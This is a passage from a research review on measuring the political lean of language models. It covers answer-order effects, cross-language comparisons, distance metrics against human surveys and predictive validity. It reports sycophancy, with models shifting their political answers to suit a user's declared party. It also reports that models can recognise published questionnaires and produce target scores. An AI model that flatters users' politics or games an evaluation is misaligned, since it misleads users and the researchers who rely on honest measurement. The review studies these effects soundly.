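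The order of the answer options can have a large effect. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half of its samples and found that average answers differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, in favour of later options. On a five-point scale that is 0.8 points, more than most of the differences between models in this field. Models also differ in which position they favour. In *SCOPE* (2025), GPT-4o mini and the Llama models favoured the first of five options, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the fourth or last. Two models shown the options in the same fixed order can therefore give different answers because of that order alone.

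The order of the options affects averages over many comparisons less than it affects individual choices. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had a model choose between two political statements, presenting each pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed the choice in about 9% of pairs, whereas repeating an identical request changed it in only 1.4%. But the scores calculated from the two orders correlated at 0.982.

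A preference for mild answers changes how far a score is from the centre but not which side it is on. Suppose a model gives 14 left-wing and six right-wing answers on a scale from −2 to 2. It scores −0.8 if all its answers are strong and −0.4 if they are all mild. Debevc and colleagues saw this when they told Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist. The share of strong answers fell from 61% to 21% on the economic axis and from 57% to 26% on the social axis. The direction of the answers changed much less, with the left-wing share on the economic axis going from 71% to 64% and the libertarian share on the social axis from 70% to 71%. Reporting direction and strength separately keeps readers from mistaking a model that prefers mild answers for a centrist one.

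When a questionnaire has no middle option, a model that would normally present both sides has to choose one. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), in which a model gave balanced answers to all 84 prompts, suggests that the left lean in other studies may be an artefact of this format. That is a good reason not to assume that forced answers resemble ordinary replies, but it doesn't explain why forced answers mostly fall on the left, since a model with no tendency either way would be about as likely to land on the right. A consistent lean in forced answers is still a property of the model, even if few users ever see it.

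### Socially approved answers

People often give the answer that makes them look good. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) suggests that training on human feedback could give models the same tendency, since this training rewards answers that people approve of.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) measured how far socially desirable responding can distort personality scores. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, played 50 invented people and filled in a questionnaire on five traits twice, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction shifted every model's score on every trait significantly in the socially desirable direction.

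The researchers then paired the same statements so that the two in each pair were about equally desirable but concerned different traits, and asked the models which one described the person better. Only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. The pairs recovered the assigned personalities somewhat less well than the ratings had, perhaps partly because there were 30 comparisons instead of 60 ratings. The experiment shows that models can give more flattering answers when told to, but it does not measure how much they do so unprompted.

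Political statements are harder to match on approval, because approving of a statement is itself a political judgment. The Political Compass Test includes a statement that "our race" has many superior qualities. A company would train its chatbot to reject this statement regardless of how the chatbot answers on policing or drugs, but the test counts the rejection as libertarian. Removing all such statements would make the score less dependent on approval, but it would also remove part of what separates authoritarians from others. A researcher can instead score the statements that almost every model rejects separately from those on which models differ.

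Telling models not to give the approved answer can bias their answers in another way. One introduction that Debevc and colleagues used told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote out their answers, this raised agreement with the statement about race by an average of 1.32 steps, on a scale with three steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It also raised agreement that astrology accurately explains many things by 1.20 steps. The instruction therefore seems to have made the models more agreeable in general rather than revealed a hidden opinion. The researchers could see this only because the questionnaire included a statement with no political content.

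### Recognizing the test

A model whose training data included a questionnaire and its scoring rules could choose its answers to get a particular score. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four psychological questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The models matched each statement to the dimension it measures with an average F1 score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. When asked to produce a given score, GPT-5 missed it by 0.10 points on average, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

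The models could have produced these results without memorizing the questionnaires, since anyone can guess that a statement about national pride concerns loyalty. GPT-5 filled in a missing keyword correctly 79% of the time, which is stronger evidence of memorization, although the average was only 39%. When the models had to reproduce a statement from its number alone, their attempts resembled the original no more closely than a general description of the trait did. Han and colleagues tested no political questionnaire, but the Political Compass Test has been online for 25 years, so recent models were probably trained on it.

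Models may also recognize a test by its form. Chalkidis had three people and three language models rank prompts by how likely a real user was to have typed them. Both groups ranked prompts made from fixed templates last. The people ranked the best-ranked kind of prompt first 14.5 percentage points more often than the template prompts, and the models did so 29.5 points more often. Chalkidis says the study doesn't show whether recognizing a test changes a model's answers.

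The usual way to check whether a model recognizes a test is to reword the statements, but rewording can also change their meaning or difficulty. A fairer comparison rewords two sets of statements, one from a famous test and one unpublished. If the scores change much more on the famous set, the model's recognition of the test is a likely cause.

### Answering the person who asks

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's views. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether it affects answers to political questionnaires even when the prompt says nothing about the user. In April 2026 they gave 1,643 items to six models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1). The items were the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 items from Pew's political typology quiz and 1,556 from Pew's surveys of Americans between 2017 and 2021.

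For 1,540 of the Pew survey questions, they compared each model's answers with those of Democrats and Republicans using the Wasserstein distance, the least movement along the answer scale that would turn one set of answers into the other, rescaled so that the maximum is 1. If a question has four options, a model always picks the first, and Democrats split evenly between the first and second, the distance is half a step out of three, or 0.17. With no introduction, every model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57 to 63% of the questions.

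The researchers then repeated 587 items with different introductions. These items were the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties and all the statements from the compass and the typology quiz. The partisan introductions were "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question" and the same sentence with "conservative Republican". A third user claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, and two others claimed to work for a progressive and a conservative think tank.

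| Introduction | Share of the 500 questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher | Within 5 points of the share with no introduction |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction moved all six models to the Republican side on most questions. On the compass statements, GPT-5 went from −1.07 to 0.47 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.26 to 0.73. Only GPT-4o stayed left of centre, at −0.50. The think tanks had weaker effects in the same directions.

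Törnberg and Schimmel report that the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left (0.081 against 0.010). The shift to the right was larger in every model, but the ratio is fragile because its denominator is close to zero. When the researchers collected three more answers to each question, the average shift towards Democrats disappeared.

Much of the asymmetry also reflects where the models started. Based on the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the models were closer to Democrats on about 74% of questions without an introduction, so only 26% could move left. The progressive introduction moved nearly 60% of these, and the conservative introduction moved just over 60% of the questions that could move right. As shares of the questions that could move, the two effects are much more similar than a ratio of eight suggests.

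The researchers' explanation is that models already assume an unnamed asker wants a left-wing answer. For the 30 most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no introduction, the models named the Democrats' answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive user and 19% for the conservative one. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

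This is suggestive, but two other results count against it. The models placed the imagined asker at 3.9, near the middle of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). And when the user claimed to be an ordinary American, a student or a retiree, the models' distance from Democrats' answers on the 30 questions changed by only 0.035, −0.008 and 0.032, compared with 0.469 for the conservative. If the usual lean were mainly an attempt to please a left-wing academic, it should have shrunk noticeably for the retiree. When asked what the asker wanted to hear, the models may have named the answer they considered right.

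The ambiguous wording of the partisan introductions is another weakness. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the user, but a model could easily take it as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) cites research that separates the two readings by contrasting "I am" with "You are". The weaker shifts for the think tanks suggest that some of the effect is real accommodation. Timoneda's results on abortion suggest the same, because users there revealed their politics only through the opinions they expressed.

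A "default" score is therefore the score for an asker who has revealed no politics. It seems to hold across several such askers, so it isn't just a product of academic audits. But it poorly predicts the answers a declared conservative will get, and a study that publishes only the default score doesn't show this difference.

### Whether movable answers leave anything to measure

If a sentence about the user can move a model's answers from left to right, the model may have no political position of its own. Bianchi and colleagues studied this adaptability, which they call "political plasticity". They expanded a set of 20 yes/no questions about economic and personal freedom to 200, partly so that models couldn't rely on remembered answers. Then they compared each model's answers after left-wing and right-wing prompting.

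Telling models in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) to take a left or right position had little effect on most of them, including GPT-4.1. Adding positions on nine topics, such as gun control and immigration, made little difference. The exceptions were Gemma 2 2B and two small GPT-5 models. Examples in the user's message had more effect. When the message included four political questions with left-wing or right-wing answers, most models shifted substantially on economic freedom, and they shifted further as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

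The researchers then reversed the test questions, so that "yes" meant less freedom. Most models moved in the wrong direction, and only the Gemma and GPT-5 models behaved as before. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the models recognized the original type of question. A simpler possibility is that the examples made the models more or less likely to say "yes", which would look like adaptation on one version of the questions and the opposite on the other.

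The last experiment supports this suspicion. It mixed both versions, used nine examples and tested larger models. The GPT-5 models still moved on both axes, but most of the others moved little, and mainly on personal freedom. Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English. The earlier shifts on economic freedom may therefore have come largely from an answering habit, though the change of models makes the comparison imperfect.

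A model whose answers stay the same when it is given a role may have firm views, or it may just be bad at following the prompt. A model whose answers change a lot can still have a clear default. In Debevc and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis with no role, 6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist. People can also fill in a questionnaire as a Marxist would and still have opinions of their own.

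Prompts also can't move models equally far in every direction. When seven of the models played left-wing authoritarians, 74% of their economic answers went in the requested direction, but only 48% of their social answers did. Outright refusals were extremely rare. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, disagreed with the statement about racial superiority, citing socialist equality. A committed communist might well answer the same way, so the failure may be partly due to the questionnaire, which counts belief in racial superiority as authoritarian.

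How to treat a change in score depends on its cause. If the score changes when the options swap places, the change is measurement error, and averaging over both orders reduces it. If it changes because the user asked for a Marxist's answers, the model is following instructions. If it changes because the user mentioned being a Republican, the model is adapting without being asked to, and averaging would hide a real effect that users will experience. The default can be measured in all three cases, but how well it describes the answers users get depends on how many of them reveal their politics. If a fifth of users presented themselves as progressives, a fifth as conservatives and the rest as neither, the middle values of Törnberg and Schimmel's ranges imply that answers would be closer to Democrats' on about 68% of the 500 questions. If half presented themselves as progressives and half as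 conservatives, the figure would be about 59%.

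## Comparing scores across languages and with human populations

A user's language can change a model's answers. Most published scores come from English questions, but people ask chatbots about politics in dozens of languages. A researcher who compares a model's English and Spanish scores has to assume that the questions measure the same thing in both languages. Comparing the model with Spaniards requires assuming that they measure the same thing in the model as in people.

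### When a translated item is a different item

Suppose a questionnaire includes the statement "Courts should give criminals harsh sentences." One translator chooses a word for "harsh" that means strict, and another chooses a word that means cruel. Fewer people will agree with the second version, even if both groups of readers have the same views on punishment.

Survey researchers describe the problem with an equation. In *Education and Attitudes Toward Migration in a Cross Country Perspective*, which compares 18 European countries, it has this form for one item in group *g*:

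*y = τ_g + λ_g·η + ε*

Here *y* is a respondent's answer and *η* is the respondent's position on the construct. The loading *λ_g* is how strongly answers depend on that position, the intercept *τ_g* is the expected answer of someone at position zero, and *ε* is everything else that affects the answer. Measurement invariance means that items relate to the construct in the same way in every group or language.

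Translating an item can change two models' scores even when their positions stay the same. Suppose the English item has an intercept of 3.0 and a loading of 0.8, so models at positions 1 and −1 average 3.8 and 2.2. If the translated word for "cruel" lowers the intercept to 2.5, they average 3.3 and 1.7, and both look less authoritarian. If a vague translation instead lowers the loading to 0.3, they average 3.3 and 2.7, and both look more moderate.

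Researchers usually distinguish three levels of invariance, which *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* sets out:

| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Relationships between constructs |
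| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores |

A model's English and Spanish scores are averages, so comparing them requires the strictest level of measurement invariance. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) point out in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* that even surveys of people often don't meet this requirement. Some political scientists consider it excessive and prefer to check whether country scores relate to other variables as theory predicts. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that this check itself assumes the scores are comparable.

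The usual statistical test needs many different respondents in each language, but a single model is only one respondent. Researchers who study language models therefore ask instead whether their conclusions hold when the language, translation or questionnaire changes.

### The Political Compass Test in three languages

In their October 2026 study, Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French, using the official version in each language. They assigned the models no role, sent each statement as a separate request at a temperature of 0.5, and repeated the questionnaire four times. The table shows how far each score moved from its English value. Positive numbers mean a move to the economic right or towards authority.

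| Model | Economic, Spanish | Economic, French | Social, Spanish | Social, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.13 | 4.78 | 0.64 | 4.18 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.94 | −1.46 | −2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | −1.72 | −0.58 | −0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | 0.31 | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.31 | −1.21 | −2.04 |

GPT-3.5 scored slightly authoritarian in French (0.31). Every other combination of model and language stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant. The largest shifts were well beyond ordinary variation between runs, since the standard deviation of a shift across the four runs never exceeded 1.09.

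The order of the models also changed. Of the ten pairs the five models form, four or five were in the opposite order from English, depending on the language and axis. These reversals are not all independent, since all four on the economic axis in Spanish arose because Mistral Large moved from rightmost to leftmost.

The official translations are not the main cause of these shifts. The researchers tested this by using DeepL, a translation program, to make new Spanish and French versions from the English. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official ones. The shifts on each axis still correlated at 0.94 or more with the original shifts, and 12 of the 13 clearest shifts remained.

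Next, the researchers reworded the questionnaire in all three languages by having DeepL translate it into German and back. This made much more difference, as the Spanish–English shifts on the economic axis show:

| Model | Official versions | New Spanish translation | All versions reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.13 | 2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | 0.25 | −1.03 |
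| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | 0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

With the reworded statements, every model was further left in Spanish than in English, though GPT-3.5 only barely. Much of this difference probably came from changes in the English scores. Rewording the English statements moved four of the five models to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, whereas with the original wording the Spanish and English scores differed by an average of 0.8 points. A researcher who finds a one-point difference between languages should first check whether rewording the questionnaire within one language has as large an effect.

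Scores also varied by language on another questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, but in a different pattern. GPT-3.5 no longer moved right in Spanish, while GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large moved left.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that no language moves all models in a common direction. This is true of the economic axis, but on the social axis the four models other than GPT-3.5 moved in the libertarian direction in both Spanish and French and with all three sets of wordings, though many of the shifts were small. These models may really give more libertarian answers in Spanish and French. But agreement is the authoritarian answer to most of the social statements, so a weaker tendency to agree in those languages would produce the same pattern. Balanced pairs of opposite statements in each language could distinguish the two explanations.

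Across models and runs, economic and social scores correlated at 0.23 in English, 0.87 in Spanish and 0.93 in French, so the number of dimensions seemed to change with language. GPT-3.5 accounts for the high correlation in French, because it scored far from the other four models on both axes. The average scores of those four are almost uncorrelated (0.05).

The study cannot separate the effect of language from the effect of wording, because every French question has a particular French wording. Both alternative versions also came from the same translation program. The study also cannot explain why models differ. Training text, the people who use a model in each language, and the effort its developer puts into each language could all contribute.

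*Same Model, Different Politics*, an April 2026 working paper from Buenos Aires, is almost certainly an earlier version of this study and should not count as a second piece of evidence. It has the same three authors, questionnaire, scoring weights and model families, and some passages are nearly identical. But the results differ considerably. In French, Qwen moved 0.63 points towards authority in the April results and 0.63 points away from it in the October results. The April scores are averaged over six roles, five of them Argentine political identities such as Peronist, while the October scores use no role. The model versions may also have changed.

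### Whether models shift together

In a preliminary draft, *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu compared two American models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick) with two Chinese ones (Qwen 3 and DeepSeek v3). They asked each model 260 World Values Survey questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, 300 times per question in each language.

For most questions, a model's answers overlapped heavily across languages, but a minority of questions produced large differences, mainly between English and Chinese. On a map that placed similar sets of answers close together, the sets grouped by language rather than by model. For example, GPT's answers in Chinese were closer to DeepSeek's answers in Chinese than to GPT's answers in English. An analyst who tested the four models only in English would have missed the differences between languages,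 which were larger than those between models.

Models also shifted together in *Clash of Languages*, a much broader study by Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026). They had 11 models write short texts on 14 topics, such as immigration and healthcare, in 16 languages. On each topic, each model wrote ten texts in favour of a position, ten against it and ten under neutral instructions. A statistical classifier then estimated where the neutral texts fell between the two sides. Differences related to language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in this placement, and differences related to the model for 12%.

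These percentages cover only the systematic variation, which was 12% of the total, so language accounted for about 7% of all variation. The other 88% was variation among texts that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic, from differently worded instructions. Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic, so Thai, for example, did not generally move texts towards one side. Adding up answers on many topics, as the Political Compass Test does, can cancel out such effects.

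Each model's pattern across languages and topics correlated fairly well (0.61) with the average of the other ten models. However, all 11 models received the same translated phrases, so an odd translation would also shift them together. Replacing one word of the instructions with a near-synonym moved the neutral position by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. Wording could so explain a good part of the language effect, though probably not all of it. The measure also doesn't show whether a text leans left or right. If a model argues one side more extremely in Greek, its neutral texts may seem to move even if they are no different from the English ones.

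Levy Yeyati and colleagues report a contrary result from Weeber, Ceron and Padó, who tested models on 239 statements from voting advice websites in German, English, French, Spanish and Italian and found hardly any differences between the languages. The study included only the six of 15 models that had passed robustness tests. This may be the main reason its result differs from the others, since the tests excluded models whose answers change with small changes in wording. The languages are also closely related, and statements about specific policies may be easier to translate than those of the Political Compass Test.

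### Three ways to measure the distance from a population

The simplest comparison uses averages. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference over *n* questions is

*MSD = Σ(m_q − h_q)² / n*

where *m_q* is the model's average answer to question *q* and *h_q* the population's. The square root is easier to interpret. An MSD of 0.022 corresponds to a typical gap of 0.15, or about 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

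A comparison of distributions also takes account of how answers are spread. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for one question is

*KL = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)*

where *pₖ* is the share of people who chose option *k* and *qₖ* the share of the model's answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

The third method is to calculate either distance for several populations and report the nearest one. Here are invented answers to the statement "The state should narrow the gap between high and low incomes."

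| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided country | 35% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 35% | 3.00 |
| Moderate country | 5% | 15% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 3.25 |
| Model | 2% | 8% | 80% | 8% | 2% | 3.00 |

The model's average score is the same as the divided country's and 0.25 points from the moderate country's. But only 10% of people in the divided country gave the answer that the model gives 80% of the time. The KL divergence, which compares the full distributions of answers, is 1.84 for the divided country and 0.42 for the moderate one. The model is therefore closer to the divided country by average score but closer to the moderate country by KL divergence.

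Swapping the model and the divided country in the formula changes the KL divergence from 1.84 to 1.51. The divergence is infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people give. Han and Liu used the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two. Both measures ignore the order of the options. If people answer "agree", a model that answers "strongly agree" gets the same score as one that answers "strongly disagree". The Wasserstein distance accounts for the order by measuring movement along the answer scale.

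The spread in a model's answers also means something different from the spread in a population's. People's answers vary mostly because people disagree with one another, whereas a model's answers vary because it is inconsistent from run to run. A good match between the two distributions is useful for simulating a survey but matters much less for describing the model's own default position.

### When the averages match and the connections do not

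Libovický compared four small models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, EuroLLM 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B) with people in six countries, using 143 prompts based on the World Values Survey. The models answered in English, German and Czech. In half of the conditions they wrote out their reasoning before giving a number, and in the rest they gave the number directly. Libovický also compared sampling with greedy decoding.

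These are the English results under sampling, compared with Americans. The last row shows the range between pairs of countries.

| Model | Answer | MSD | KL divergence | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Direct | 0.073 | 2.99 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3 | After reasoning | 0.059 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| Mistral | Direct | 0.041 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| Mistral | After reasoning | 0.022 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
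| EuroLLM | Direct | 0.059 | 0.72 | 1.56 |
| EuroLLM | After reasoning | 0.125 | 0.97 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Direct | 0.074 | 1.27 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 | After reasoning | 0.062 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| Pairs of countries | | 0.009–0.069 | 0.07–0.44 | 0.64–0.95 |

Reasoning brought the average answers of three models closer to those of Americans but moved EuroLLM's further away. Greedy decoding gave a larger MSD than sampling in all eight comparisons. Libovický therefore recommends reasoning, sampling and at least 100 samples, and notes that KL divergence becomes fully stable only with several hundred samples.

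Part of the advantage of sampling may come from averaging. Averaging varied answers tends to pull a score towards the middle of the scale, whether the answers come from a model or a divided population. Even a model that answered at random could therefore look fairly close to people on many questions. Also reporting the distance between random answers and human answers would show how much of the match comes from averaging.

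Libovický's own measure, self-correlation distance, compares how answers to different questions correlate in a model and in a human population. Suppose people who want a larger role for religion are somewhat more likely to say that mothers should stay at home, with a correlation of 0.3. If the correlation across a model's conversations is 0.9, the model links the two views much too strongly, even if its average answer to each question matches the human average. Libovický builds one table of correlations between every pair of questions for the model and another for humans, subtracts the human table from the model's, and takes the square root of the sum of the squared differences. With only these two questions, the distance is √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85, because each correlation appears twice in the table.

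Mistral with reasoning has an MSD of 0.022, the same as the distance between Britain and Czechia, so its average answers could be those of a Western country. But its self-correlation distance from Americans is 1.62, far above the range of 0.64 to 0.95 between countries. Someone who used it to simulate American voters would get roughly the right average on each question but far too few voters with unusual combinations of views, such as the dockworker.

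The cause of the distance differs between models. Libovický also reports the overall strength of the correlations, which is 2.80 for Mistral and 1.66 for Americans, so Mistral's answers are too strongly correlated with one another. Llama 3 with reasoning has an overall strength of 1.70, close to the American figure, but its distance is still 1.29, so different questions must be correlated in its answers than in people's.

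Two features of the study could inflate these distances. Each model answered all the questions in one conversation, which may have created some of the correlations. The correlations also contain random error, which for two unrelated questions is about 0.10 with 100 conversations, compared with 0.02 for the 2,596 Americans in the survey. The full results include exceptions to Libovický's statement that models were always further from people than people were from one another. For example, Llama 3, answering in German after reasoning, was 0.89 from China, which is within the human range.

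A small self-correlation distance is not evidence of cultural closeness either. Germany and Iran differ most in their average answers, but the distance between them (0.66) is smaller than the distance between the United States and Britain (0.79). This is probably because answers are only weakly correlated with each other in both Germany and Iran, and two tables of small correlations can't be far apart.

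A study that names the country closest to a model should also report the distance, because one country will always be closest even if none is close. In the same results, EuroLLM, a model built for European languages, had average answers closest to Iran's when it answered directly in English. The distance was 0.045, almost the same as between the United States and Iran.

### Ten questions and a map of the world

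Researchers often present such comparisons on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two axes, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) placed five versions of GPT on the map, using ten survey questions on topics such as national pride, respect for authority and abortion. The models were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

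Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise in August 2026 with 12 models and data from 88 countries. They asked each question in 30 ways, combining three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being". They also repeated one wording ten times. For each model and question they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

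*NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture*

Here *σ_seed* is the standard deviation of a model's answers across repeated runs, *σ_prompt* is the standard deviation across the 30 wordings, and *σ_culture* is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. When the ratio is above 1, the noise is larger than the typical difference between models.

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). National pride, a natural item for measuring in-group loyalty, exceeded this threshold for seven of the 11 models with a valid ratio, while respect for authority did so for only four of 12. Newer or larger models were not necessarily more reliable. GPT-4o exceeded the threshold on six of the ten questions, and the smaller GPT-4o mini exceeded it on two. Asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 25 of the 29 other wordings differently from the first.

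Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between countries. Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused some questions. Llama 3.1 8B never answered about homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, never answered about national pride. The other ten models were all in the self-expression half, consistent with the general result of the earlier study. However, all the questions were in English, so the study doesn't show where the Chinese and Arabic models would be placed if questioned in the languages of their main users.

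The threshold of 1 is stricter than it looks. If the standard deviations are 0.3 across runs, 0.6 across wordings and 0.8 between models, adding the first two gives a ratio of 1.13. But independent errors combine as √(0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.67, which gives a ratio of 0.84. The ratio also describes a single answer, and an average over 30 wordings is much more precise, provided that the wordings are a fair sample of those people use. And since *σ_culture* depends on which models are in the study, adding one unusual model would make all the others look more reliable. The findings are thus a good argument against placing a model on the map after asking each question once, but a weaker one against a carefully averaged position. Nguyen and Ahmad describe the ratio as a test of reliability, not validity.

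### Choosing the people to compare with

A human reference sample should represent the population that the study names. The PI34 comparison used Czech volunteers, four-fifths of them women, who do not represent that population. Sample size is a smaller concern, because with 1,200 respondents and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the random error in an average is only about 0.03 points.

The World Values Survey is a better source for many purposes. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reports that the latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. The organizers translate the questionnaire into every language that is the first language of at least 15% of a country's population, and reuse earlier translations of repeated questions. Researchers can therefore give a model the same wording that people in each country answered.

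Researchers often change the wording of survey questions when they give them to models. Libovický replaced "your life" with "human life" in some questions to prevent refusals. A person with no close relatives might call family unimportant in their own life but very important in human life, so the model and the survey respondents answered slightly different questions. When Nguyen and Ahmad reworded a question about the importance of God to avoid refusals, its typical noise-to-signal ratio was 1.45, compared with 0.95 for the original wording.

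The survey's latest wave took place between 2017 and 2022, and opinion on subjects such as immigration may have changed since. Differences between a 2026 model and these respondents could partly result from that change. Comparing two waves of the survey for the same country shows how large such changes can be.

It also helps to have each respondent's answers instead of published averages, because correlations and the spread of one person's answers can't be calculated from averages. With individual answers, researchers can also split the human sample in two and measure the distance between the halves. No model can be expected to match the human data more closely than the halves match each other. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a similar benchmark for their simulated Lithuanian employees. On their index of similarity to human data, the best language model scored 0.81, and the real answers of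 the same 100 people scored 0.89. A simple statistical model fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82.

Han and Liu placed people and language models on one scale by fitting an item response model to both. The models were clearly separate from the roughly 6,800 human respondents in all three languages. But a common scale assumes that each question relates to ideology in the same way for people and for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites research in which this kind of assumption failed for a personality questionnaire, partly because the models agreed with opposite statements. The gap that Han and Liu found could therefore reflect different politics, different answering habits or both. Comparing the gap on ordinary and reverse-keyed items would help to separate these explanations.

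## Checking the scores against what models write and do

People usually ask a chatbot to summarize a tax plan or help with an essay about one, and seldom ask whether it agrees with a statement about taxing the rich. An economic equity score is useful to them only if it predicts which way the summaries and essay help lean, which is predictive validity applied to language models.

### What a fair test needs

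The basic test is to score several models on a political dimension, measure the political lean of their essays or summaries, and correlate the two. Both measurements should use the same version of each model, the same system prompt and the same language. They should also cover the same topics, because nobody should expect answers about income inequality to predict what a model writes about abortion. The models' scores also have to differ enough, since correlations shrink when scores cluster.

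Measurement error weakens the correlation further:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the behaviour measure)*

If the true correlation is 0.7 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the expected observed correlation is 0.45. A study of 26 models would fail to reach statistical significance more than a third of the time.

### No clear link in 26 models

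Sakhawat and colleagues had the 26 models that took their three questionnaires also rate the slant of 1,063 news articles, from −3 (far left) to 3 (far right). They compared the ratings with labels from Ground News, a website that combines three organizations' judgements of news outlets. They then tested whether questionnaire scores predicted the models' errors.

| Questionnaire score | Error it should predict | Change per point | *p* |
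|---|---|---|---|
| SapplyValues progressivism | Size of error on far-right articles minus size on far-left ones | −0.153 | 0.066 |
| 8Values economic equality | Direction of error on centrist articles | 0.008 | 0.244 |
| 8Values social progress | Direction of error on centrist articles | −0.002 | 0.790 |
| Political Compass economic | Size of error on right-leaning articles | 0.006 | 0.855 |

None of the four relationships was significant. The researchers conclude that questionnaire answers and task performance may reflect different aspects of how models work. That may be true, but the result is weak evidence for it, because with only 26 models a true correlation of 0.3 would go undetected about two times in three.

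The last row doesn't rule out a large effect, even though it looks like the clearest null result. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.07 per point, and the models span six points on the compass's economic axis. The models at the two ends could therefore differ by about 0.4 in their average error, which is a lot when the overall average is 1.4. All 26 models were also left of centre on that axis, so the study can't show how a right-leaning model would rate the articles.

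In the first row, the *p*-value corresponds to a correlation of about −0.37, with an interval from −0.66 to 0.02. We would expect a negative correlation if progressive models placed right-wing outlets further from the centre and left-wing ones closer to it. However, the far-left category contains 78 ratings from 26 models, so it covers only three articles. The researchers' finding that models recognize far-left content much more accurately than far-right content (19% against 2%) depends on the same three articles.

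The labels are another weakness, because every article gets its outlet's label. A football report on a far-right website counts as far-right. This matters less for the direction of errors on centrist articles. When two models rate the same articles, the difference between their average signed errors equals the difference between their average ratings, so wrong labels cancel out. They don't cancel out when comparing the size of errors, which also doesn't show whether a model placed an article too far left or too far right.

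How a model labels political slant is also a poor measure of its own slant. A socialist who studies the media for a living can label newspapers accurately. Even a convincing null result on this task would be weak evidence about slant in the model's essays or advice.

### Models trained to lean

Researchers who need more variation between models can create it through further training. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 200 answers to economics questions. The answers were right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced, and were written in either dry academic prose or the usual chatbot tone. None mentioned parties or politicians.

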